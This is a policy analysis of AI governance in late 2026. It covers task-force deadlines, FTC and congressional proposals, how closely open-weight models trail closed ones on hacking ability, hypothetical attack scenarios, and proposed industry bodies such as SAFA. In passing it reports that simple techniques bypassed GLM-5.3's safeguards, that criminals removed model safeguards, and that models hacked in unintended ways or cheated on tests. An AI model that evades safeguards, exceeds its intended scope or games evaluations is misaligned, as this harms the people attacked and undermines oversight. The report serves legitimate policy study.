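The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. One of its vice chairs is to build a system for companies to report hacks and other problems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the members asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules.

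In early December the task force and the six companies set deadlines for the September accord. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. These deadlines let outsiders see which companies are late. However, the commitments are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

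Trump's own position moved back and forth during these weeks. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His statements could support almost any prediction of what the task force will demand in February.

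### Where binding rules could come from next

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has more legal power than the task force. In October, according to CBS News, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

The FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers, and breaking a safety promise may count as deception. Voluntary pledges could therefore become legally enforceable without a new law. This route is slow because the FTC can usually seek fines only after it has obtained an order against a company and the company has broken it. It is also partial because a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. A developer that never promised to withhold a dangerous model would not be deceiving anyone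 by publishing it.

The three main proposals before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The proposals differ in what they would require before anything goes wrong.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What it would add | Main limitation |
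|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Reporting and outside checks, with emergency power to block a model | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Would need support from a president who opposes "robust regulation" |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

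Of the three, only the MONITOR Act is built around a full release standard, because it would require approval before publication. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. This is a large change from July, when the FRONTIER Act would have replaced the California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The change should please the states but makes the bills less attractive to Republicans such as Cruz, for whom a single national standard was a main reason to legislate.

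The latest British initiative is even softer. In early December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles III hosted in Scotland two months earlier. The ten principles include keeping humans in control and making models "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. The companies had made more specific promises to the White House in 2023.

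### Too little harm, or too many obstacles

One explanation for the lack of a federal law is that the incidents did too little damage. Nobody died, no hospital closed and no city lost power. The known victims were mostly companies, and most Americans noticed no change. None of the disclosed break-ins approached the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that would have justified an emergency order under July's FRONTIER Act. Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, seemed to share this view of what makes Congress act. He told reporters that senators should return to Washington to deal with a "catastrophic event" if one happened before the election.

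Past cases count against this explanation. The Metcalf and Colonial Pipeline attacks also killed nobody, but both led to binding rules because regulators already had the legal power to issue them. No federal agency has that power over AI releases, so the administration had to use existing export controls in June and issue a reporting order with no penalty in October. Mythos also counts against the explanation, because it prompted the strongest federal action of the year before it had hurt anyone.

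The other explanation is that the political obstacles are too large. The 2026 incidents had several features that helped bring about mandatory standards in older industries: the cause was reasonably clear, only a handful of companies were responsible, and drafts of a law were ready within days. Warner claimed that he had not met a single senator from either party who thought Congress should do nothing. But the people who all said they wanted action disagreed about who should hold the power and whether a federal law should replace the states' laws, and many Republicans feared slowing the US in its race with China.

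A dispute over state rules also helped to stop a data security law after the Equifax breach, and reliability standards for the electric grid were delayed because the bills containing them also included divisive measures. Overriding state law has been a similar obstacle for AI, since one side demands it in exchange for a safety law and the other refuses.

Both explanations may also be premature. Early December is only about five months after the Hugging Face disclosure, and an election took up part of that time. Congress took nine months to pass its main law after the anthrax letters and two years after the 2003 blackout. An AI law passed in 2027 would not be unusually slow by comparison.

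On balance, the obstacles explain more than the small size of the harms, because small harms have prompted action elsewhere when an official had the power to take it. A much larger harm might still overcome the obstacles. Democrats will lead the new Congress from January, which will help to separate the two explanations. If it passes a law without a worse incident happening first, the main problem was probably who held power. The test is imperfect because Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

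Even a law passed quickly might address the wrong danger for open-weight models. In most of the 2026 break-ins, models went beyond what their developers intended, often before release, and the responses are aimed at that problem. OpenAI cut its training runs off from the internet, the accord covers models that hack "in unintended ways", and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions. None of these measures would clearly apply to a criminal who downloads a model that follows instructions exactly.

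## What kind of open-weight incident could force binding release rules

Open-weight models are now good enough at hacking to be useful to criminals, and they reach each new level of skill only a few months after the best closed models. Even so, a disaster involving one of them might not lead to a release rule. Officials would have to show that the downloaded model made a difference, and then find someone they have the power to regulate.

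### How far open-weight models trail

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023, partly by testing them in simulated networks called "cyber ranges". In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

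Other testers get similar answers. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology puts the lag at around four months. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, matched a closed model that Anthropic had introduced in June.

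Closed and open-weight models are both improving fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By 1 December, two OpenAI models had compromised AISI's hardest network in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI ran those tests with the models' safeguards switched off, as an attacker would run a downloaded model. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model should be able to do this by about the middle of 2027.

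### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed time to test and strengthen its controls. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime.

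Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on hardened software, Z.ai measured a score of 54.4 percent, up from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78 percent. Z.ai got these gains by training GLM-5.2 further, so a regulator watching only for huge new training runs could have missed them.

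Two weeks is about a ninth of even the shortest estimate of the lag. It gave Z.ai's partners a chance to fix some flaws but did little to change what attackers could get by the autumn. Z.ai's protections also work much better on its own servers than on anyone else's. The reporters Baptista and Chen describe systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training that teaches it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training goes with the published weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used them.

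That training seems to give weak protection. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting access to such models. But Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its 13 simulated attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

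Irregular also found a reason to treat some scores with caution. When its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code the model had memorized in training contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs they examined. An attacker would get less of this help against software whose code has never been public.

### Whether the harm has been manageable

So far, open-weight models have done much less visible damage than these results might suggest, though there are signs of criminal interest. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing in June how easy it was to get around GLM-5.2's restrictions. In August, the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This does not establish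 that the attackers used open weights, because an open-source agent, which is software that lets a model take actions, can also run on a hosted model.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has made the best-known case for calm. In early October Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had leaked in April as an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, its weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert expected a clear increase in security incidents but thought it would look like existing trends speeding up. Epoch AI, a research group, mentions the related argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch caused no catastrophe. That is weaker evidence about open weights, because OpenAI could monitor GPT-5.5's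 users and block them.

A rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people in the field called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The disclosures do not show that attackers are winning, since defenders find and disclose flaws too. Lambert also cites an experiment in which Epoch AI's staff used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal would still have to get people to visit such a page, so finding the flaw is only one step in an attack.

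In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries more about the criminal economy as a whole. Saxe argues that no single task limits most of it, but that privately run models could help criminals with many tasks at once. If so, the harm would build gradually as criminals reorganised their work, and a quiet month after a release would be weak evidence that the release was harmless.

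Open-weight models have also helped defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the year's best-known AI incident, safeguards on American closed models blocked its staff's requests for help, so they used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. A rule that kept such models private would have removed that option. Security teams with similar experiences could become influential opponents of a strict release rule, even after a disaster.

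Lambert's argument fits the first weeks after GLM-5.3's release reasonably well, but it is less reassuring about 2027, because attackers rarely reveal their tools and open-weight models will keep improving.

### What experts expect

On 15 October, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues. The study examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions. Publishing predictions before a disaster is useful because people tend to interpret a disaster as confirming what they already believed.

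Casper said in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) that the study counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use similar thresholds. Casper thought the kinds of harm were fairly predictable, because companies and government institutes already focus on biological, chemical and cyber risks. He also expected a very large attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

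The last of these expectations does not determine the political outcome. If the attackers used a badly guarded closed model, lawmakers would have good reason to regulate how companies run hosted models but much less reason to regulate the publication of weights.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* by the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, between 19 May and 10 June. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50 percent chance by 2030 and a 75 percent chance by 2034. The US government issued its order against Anthropic two days after the survey closed, but the order did not count as such a restriction because the models were already out.

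The median expert also gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25 percent chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16 percent chance of such an event by 2031, roughly a third of the odds of a restricted release by 2030. Multiplying medians is only approximate, and the survey's damage threshold is a hundred times the Belfer study's. But experts evidently think governments could restrict a release without waiting for a disaster of that size.

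Restricting one release would still fall well short of a standing rule for all releases. Forecasters who expected governments to act late argued that companies' voluntary restraint would replace regulation, and that governments usually regulate the use of a technology rather than its publication.

### Proving that the model mattered

When someone misuses a hosted model, the provider may have a record of the requests and the account that made them. If an attacker runs the model on their own machine, the best evidence is on that machine, which the police may never find. Investigators of the 2001 anthrax letters could at least test the powder, but an AI model may leave nothing on a victim's computers that identifies it.

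The forensic methods are also young. *FALC* (2026) proposes a research agenda of technical questions for investigators to ask about crimes at each stage of a model's life, from development onwards. A court or a congressional committee could easily face the problem before the methods are ready.

For an incident to force binding release rules, investigators would need to show that the model let the attackers do something they could not otherwise have done, not just that it was on a suspect's computer. The developer could reply that the attackers already had the skill, or that another model would have helped them just as much. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) gives that defence some support. It cites a November report in which the Government Accountability Office found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks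 when its investigators asked.

The defence is less convincing for hacking, where Anthropic's tests found a large difference between a safeguarded closed model and GLM-5.3. The clearest proof would probably be a record of inexperienced attackers whom closed models refused and who then succeeded with a downloaded one. Politicians may act on weaker evidence, as Congress did after the anthrax letters.

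### Five possible incidents

The table gives a rough judgement of how lawmakers would see five kinds of incident if each involved an open-weight model.

| Incident | Visible harm | Proof that the model mattered | Would a closed model have served as well? | Who could be regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on hospitals or power | High | Good if police seize the attackers' computers | Probably not, if safeguards against hacking hold | Hospitals and utilities first, then sites that host models |
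| Biological attack | Possibly extreme | Difficult | Uncertain | Laboratories and DNA suppliers, then developers |
| Very large theft | High in money, low for most people | Possible but slow | Probably not, if safeguards hold | Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Many small harms | Low each time, large in total | Weak in most cases | Often | No obvious group |
| Foiled plot | None | Often the best, with a suspect and a computer in custody | Often, for planning | Developers and hosting sites, if officials choose |

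An attack on hospitals or the power grid would be the hardest to ignore, but the first new rules would probably apply to hospitals or power companies, as they did to pipeline owners after the Colonial Pipeline attack. Better defences would be a sensible response, since they work whichever model the attacker uses. They would also let politicians show they had acted without having to settle the argument about open weights.

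A biological attack could create the strongest demand for a release rule, but it is also the case where AI's contribution is least certain. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI can help with planning but that major barriers to carrying out an attack remain, and it stresses that any estimate for biological terrorism is very uncertain. The pending bills on DNA screening would be much easier to pass quickly than a new system for licensing models.

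A huge theft would meet the $1 billion threshold without alarming most people. In late October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions, according to a report Lambert cites. Crypto companies have a long history of such losses, as Lambert points out, so the incident is not good evidence of what AI has changed. But it suggests that the public would first ask what was wrong with the exchange.

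Small harms could add up to the most damage but have the least effect on the law. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, more than double the 2022 figure. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expected losses of between $46 billion and $70 billion in 2031, depending on how fast AI progresses, and many thought AI-enabled fraud would be a main cause. But thousands of separate frauds do not give Congress one event to investigate. Terrorism may follow the same pattern. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effects of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told Juelich that they had begun using AI years ago, but no single attack made this widely known.

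A foiled plot could lead to binding release rules even without victims. The rifle attack on the Metcalf substation caused no major outage, yet it led to a binding rule because people could imagine a worse attack. Police who stop a plot may also have the suspect, the computer and the record of what the model did. But critics can always argue that the suspect would have failed. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) uses as a test case a near miss in which nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already knew some toxicology.

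The incident most likely to produce a release rule therefore seems to be one in which inexperienced criminals do serious harm to hospitals or a power company, and arrests soon afterwards show how they used the model. Without arrests, politicians would probably concentrate on the victims' poor security. If the police stopped the criminals before they did serious harm, Congress might feel little pressure to act.

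### When the developer is in another country

The companies that ran American reactors, transmission lines and offshore wells had valuable property that American officials could inspect and, in many cases, shut down. The developers of the leading open-weight models, by contrast, are mostly Chinese. An American release standard would bind Meta or OpenAI, but it might not reach the company whose model the attackers used.

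Z.ai shows how limited American leverage is. The US government restricted exports of American technology to the company in January 2025, but Z.ai later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes that Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and plans to list in Shanghai too. Its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion by July. With that much to lose, Z.ai has reason to avoid trouble with regulators, but those that matter most to it are in Hong Kong and mainland China.

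After a disaster, the federal government would probably choose something other than an industry standard, such as a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Such a ban would be quick to announce, but it would mostly affect people who obey the law, because a criminal could keep using a copy. It would also take useful models away from businesses that chose them for low cost or privacy.

Export controls have similar limits. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Anthropic could obey the June order by switching off its hosted models, but nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

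The most promising place to enforce rules may be the computers that run the models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so storing it at one byte per parameter takes about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many users therefore have to rent machines, and a law could require rental companies to check their customers and look for signs of attacks. Sites such as Hugging Face could have to test models before listing them. This approach resembles the law passed after the anthrax letters, which regulated a limited number of laboratories. But foreign companies also rent out computers, and developers keep producing smaller models. Z.ai has already released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters.

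An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a major attack could lead to heavy-handed rules, including controls on safety filters, compulsory data collection and restrictions on distributing models. It argues that these rules could slow American AI development and benefit China, and that AI companies should reduce the risk of terrorism themselves. Fear of such rules could motivate them to do so, as fear of stricter regulation motivated nuclear operators.

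AI companies share fewer interests than nuclear operators did, though, because a ban on open-weight models would remove cheap competitors to the companies that sell hosted access. Those companies might welcome a ban, which makes a joint standard with open-weight developers less likely.

Beijing could require Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek to pass a test before they publish their models, which Washington can't do. Casper argues in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* that the two countries have a converging interest in overseeing the most capable open-weight models. China's hospitals and power stations are as exposed to attacks using a published model as those in other countries. An attack that harmed people in China could therefore do more to produce a release rule for the leading open-weight developers than a similar attack in the United States. It is less clear how Beijing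 would react to an attack that harmed only Americans, since Chinese companies have won many foreign users by publishing their weights.

### One attack, month by month

Suppose that in January 2027 a small criminal group with little experience uses a modified open-weight model to disable the computers of several dozen American hospitals. Ambulances have to go elsewhere, doctors postpone operations, and more than 50 patients die because of the delays.

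For the first few weeks, nobody outside the group knows that AI was involved. Journalists ask why the hospitals were so poorly protected. Health officials start drafting security requirements for hospitals that accept Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, because they can already set conditions for these hospitals.

In April, police in another country arrest a member of the group and find a copy of the model with a record of its work. Closed-model providers search their records and discover that the group had tried their models first and been refused. This is close to the best proof investigators could hope for, and it has taken three months to get. Hugging Face removes the model the same day, but copies remain on other sites and on private machines. The Chinese developer points out that the criminals had removed the model's safeguards.

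Within days, the White House could ban American companies from using the developer's models, but Congress would need longer. Members would return to the bills they were discussing in 2026 and to the old disagreement over whether a federal law should replace state laws. They would also have to decide whether the law should cover developers, hosting sites or companies that rent out computers, since most of the 2026 proposals were written with American developers in mind.

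If Congress moved as fast as it did after the anthrax letters, it would pass a law in October 2027, nine months after the attack. If the rules took as long as enforceable grid standards did after the 2003 blackout, they would begin to apply in November 2030, 46 months after the attack.

### How often open models would catch up in the meantime

If a rule takes T months and open-weight models trail closed ones by L months, open-weight models would catch up T ÷ L times, rounded down, before the rule is in place. Each time, they would reach the level that the best closed models had L months earlier.

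If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, they would match the best closed models of January 2027 in May and those of May in September, both before the October law. With a seven-month lag, they would match only the January models before the law, in August.

| Path to a rule | Catch-ups with a four-month lag | Catch-ups with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 month, as with the first pipeline order | 0 | 0 |
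| 6 months, as with the offshore safety rule | 1 | 0 |
| 9 months | 2 | 1 |
| 46 months | 11 | 6 |

The two faster cases relied on existing legal powers. No federal agency has similar powers over the publication of weights, so the slower cases are a more realistic guide for AI.

The calculation assumes that the lag stays constant, although it narrowed between 2025 and July 2026. A ban on publishing model weights in China could widen it sharply, and a single leak of a closed model's weights could reduce it to zero. The calculation also measures capability, not harm. An open model that catches up may add little danger if defenders have used the lag to fix the flaws it can find.

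The lag between closed and open-weight models gives regulators some warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a steady lead of about six months would let closed developers warn everyone and prepare for the dangers of open models. Lawmakers could use the same lead by basing a release rule on what the best closed models can already do, since open-weight models will probably be able to do the same within months. A rule based on the model that the hospital attackers had used would be out of date before it took effect.

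Even a well-written law would apply only to models that developers had not yet published, and could not recall those already available for download. By October 2027, those would probably include one able to break into a network like the one that only two OpenAI models had compromised by December 2026.

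## Attempts in 2026 to build an AI enforcement body before a disaster

In 2026, some of the largest AI developers asked for a body to police them, and the US Treasury secretary helped design one. Most proposals copied FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organization. By early December, none had produced a body with legal power. Most designs work best when developers keep their models on their own servers, so such a body might be of little use after an attack with a model anyone can download.

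### How the idea reached the White House and stalled

In April, Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed building an AI enforcement body from the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had founded. Every major developer except xAI belonged to the Forum, but it had no power over its members. Thomas wanted Congress to make membership compulsory and create an agency that would supervise the Forum and have the final say over its rules and penalties.

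In June, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a plan for federal regulation. Google's plan, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, was the closest to Thomas's. It proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, modeled partly on FINRA, the power grid's standards body NERC and state bar associations. Industry would fund FARO and a federal agency would supervise it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. FARO would also oversee audits before companies released their most advanced models. But Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2026), called these audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused one.

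Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, brought the idea to a much wider audience on 14 July. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body that would test the most capable models before release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) stressed that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, bitter rivals, both praised the plan.

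Days later it emerged that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reported that the proposed body would answer to the SEC and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, which Trump had not yet seen. Officials had not settled how to fund the body, which tests it would run or what the SEC would do.

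The plan was partly a reaction to the government's actions in June, when it forced Anthropic to take two models offline and got OpenAI to make significant changes to another model before release. Both companies thought this was excessive. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking. A supervised industry body offered the developers more predictable treatment and gave the banks a role in setting the standards.

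On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled more expensive American ones, and AI shares fell. The release prompted officials to speed up their work on clearer rules, but it also gave opponents of the plan an argument against it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, called the model "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

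Trump administration officials drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for the leading AI developers. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the draft had circulated inside the administration but had stalled. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed new AI rules. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises later reporting by The Information.

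### The companies go ahead without a supervisor

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), became public nine days later. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. No launch appears to have been reported by early December.

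SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing promises. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, already does some testing, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up.

For the leading posts, the group discussed people including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and two former White House technology advisers, one from each party. For scientific advice, it considered Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list, but the names suggest that the companies wanted people with standing outside the industry.

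The SAFA proposal is considerably weaker than the one it replaced. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. SAFA would have FINRA's structure but not its compulsory membership, so it would be more like the Frontier Model Forum with a larger staff. Five days after the SAFA report, the same three companies signed the September accord at the White House. That accord also has no penalties.

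SAFA's founders also don't expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of assessments. SAFA would decide which models are advanced enough to need assessment, and could assess those developers' models later if they crossed that threshold. Some people in the industry worry that open-weight developers would then be held to standards written by their competitors.

### What a supervised body would do

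FINRA polices more than 3,000 brokerage firms on a budget of about $1.3 billion, funded by industry fees. It can make minor rule changes immediately, after which the public has 60 days to comment and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes need comment and approval first, which often takes a few months. Thomas wanted an AI body to work the same way, so that it could replace an outdated test immediately but would need approval before imposing a new duty.

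In Thomas's example, a developer tests a new model and finds that it scores above a set level on questions relevant to biological weapons. The developer must then run further safety tests and submit the results. If they are inadequate, it must improve the model's protections or withhold the model. A developer that releases the model anyway faces a fine and a suspension of the model. If the industry body does nothing, the supervising agency can go to court itself.

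In July Thomas filled in much of the detail. Membership would cover any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations, a level that only a handful of models then reached. The supervising agency would control this threshold, because existing members might otherwise set it to suit themselves. In April Thomas had wanted every member company to have a board seat. Under the July plan, the companies would elect a smaller group of board members, and independent board members would outnumber that group by two or three.

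The supervisor could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the industry's response was inadequate. Inspectors would examine a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, including models that a company used only internally. The rules would therefore have covered the OpenAI research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, which was never released. A company could appeal against a penalty to the board, then the supervisor, then a federal court.

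Funding is a larger problem than it was for nuclear power. Thomas expects good AI engineers to cost roughly $1 million a year each, so a hundred of them would cost almost as much as the nuclear operators' institute spends in total. Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass it on to all their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withhold a large share of the budget, and customers running foreign or open-weight models on American machines would contribute too.

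Hassabis proposed a gentler start, in which companies would voluntarily share models for testing "up to 30 days before release". Fortune (2026) described this as at least 30 days, but the original wording is weaker, since a company could comply by sharing a model the week before launch. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write secret ones so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

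Starting with a voluntary scheme makes some sense, because nobody yet knows how well the tests work. But Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were ready, or by when. NERC's voluntary rules had no such deadline and lasted almost four decades.

### Rival designs

In an essay on 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that government officials should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under the company's framework, developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results, accept independent evaluation, maintain security programmes and report regularly on risks. Anthropic wanted Congress to override state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as this framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments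 to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

Two days after the essay, the Commerce Department used export controls to do roughly what Amodei had described, and Anthropic was the target. The company's objection was consistent with its earlier position, since it had asked for a legal process with published criteria and got neither. The episode shows that the value of a power to block depends on the rules for using it.

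OpenAI's plan was between Google's and Anthropic's. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for federal law because voluntary commitments are not enough, and would build on the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. But its federal evaluator could not stop a company from deploying a model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which compares the two companies' plans.

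Another approach is for the government to license private inspectors. A California bill, S.B. 813, would set up a commission to license "independent verification organizations". AI companies could choose to have one of these check their work in return for some protection from lawsuits. Thomas objects that a company can stay out, so the scheme would not stop a careless developer from undercutting a careful one. The commission would also have to rerun many of the tests to know whether the inspectors were doing their job.

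*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes enforcing standards through insurance. Leading developers would own a mutual insurer that enforced standards and reviewed incidents, so each would have a financial stake in the others' behaviour. This is similar to the arrangement behind the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and companies could set it up by contract. However, it depends on developers facing enough liability to want cover, and a company in Beijing that publishes weights for free faces little risk of liability in American courts.

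| Design | Who sets the standards | Compulsory? | Who could stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Industry body with an independent majority on its board | Yes | The body, then the supervising agency |
| Hassabis | Standards body under federal oversight | Later, once the tests work | Nobody at first, then the body |
| Google | Industry-funded body under a federal agency | Audits are voluntary | Not specified |
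| OpenAI | Federal government, building on state laws | Yes | Nobody |
| Anthropic (2026) | Federal government | Yes | The government |
| Licensed verifiers | State commission | No | Nobody, though a company could lose legal protection |
| SAFA | The developers | No | Nobody, on the plans known so far |

### Capture and antitrust

A body that depends on an industry for money and expertise may come to serve it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, compare this danger to the one at credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis earned their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA tries to prevent this by having 12 public members on its board and 10 from industry. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that public members can acquire conflicts of interest, so the board's independent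 majority may not last.

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (Steele, 2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but not as a substitute for public oversight. Thomas agrees that such a body needs a public supervisor, but argues that AI companies already have enormous influence through private lobbying and that a formal body would at least make them argue for their rules in public. This is a fair reply to people who assume the alternative is a strong, independent regulator, because the United States doesn't have one for AI. The argument is less convincing for SAFA, which would have no supervisor and no duty to consult the public.

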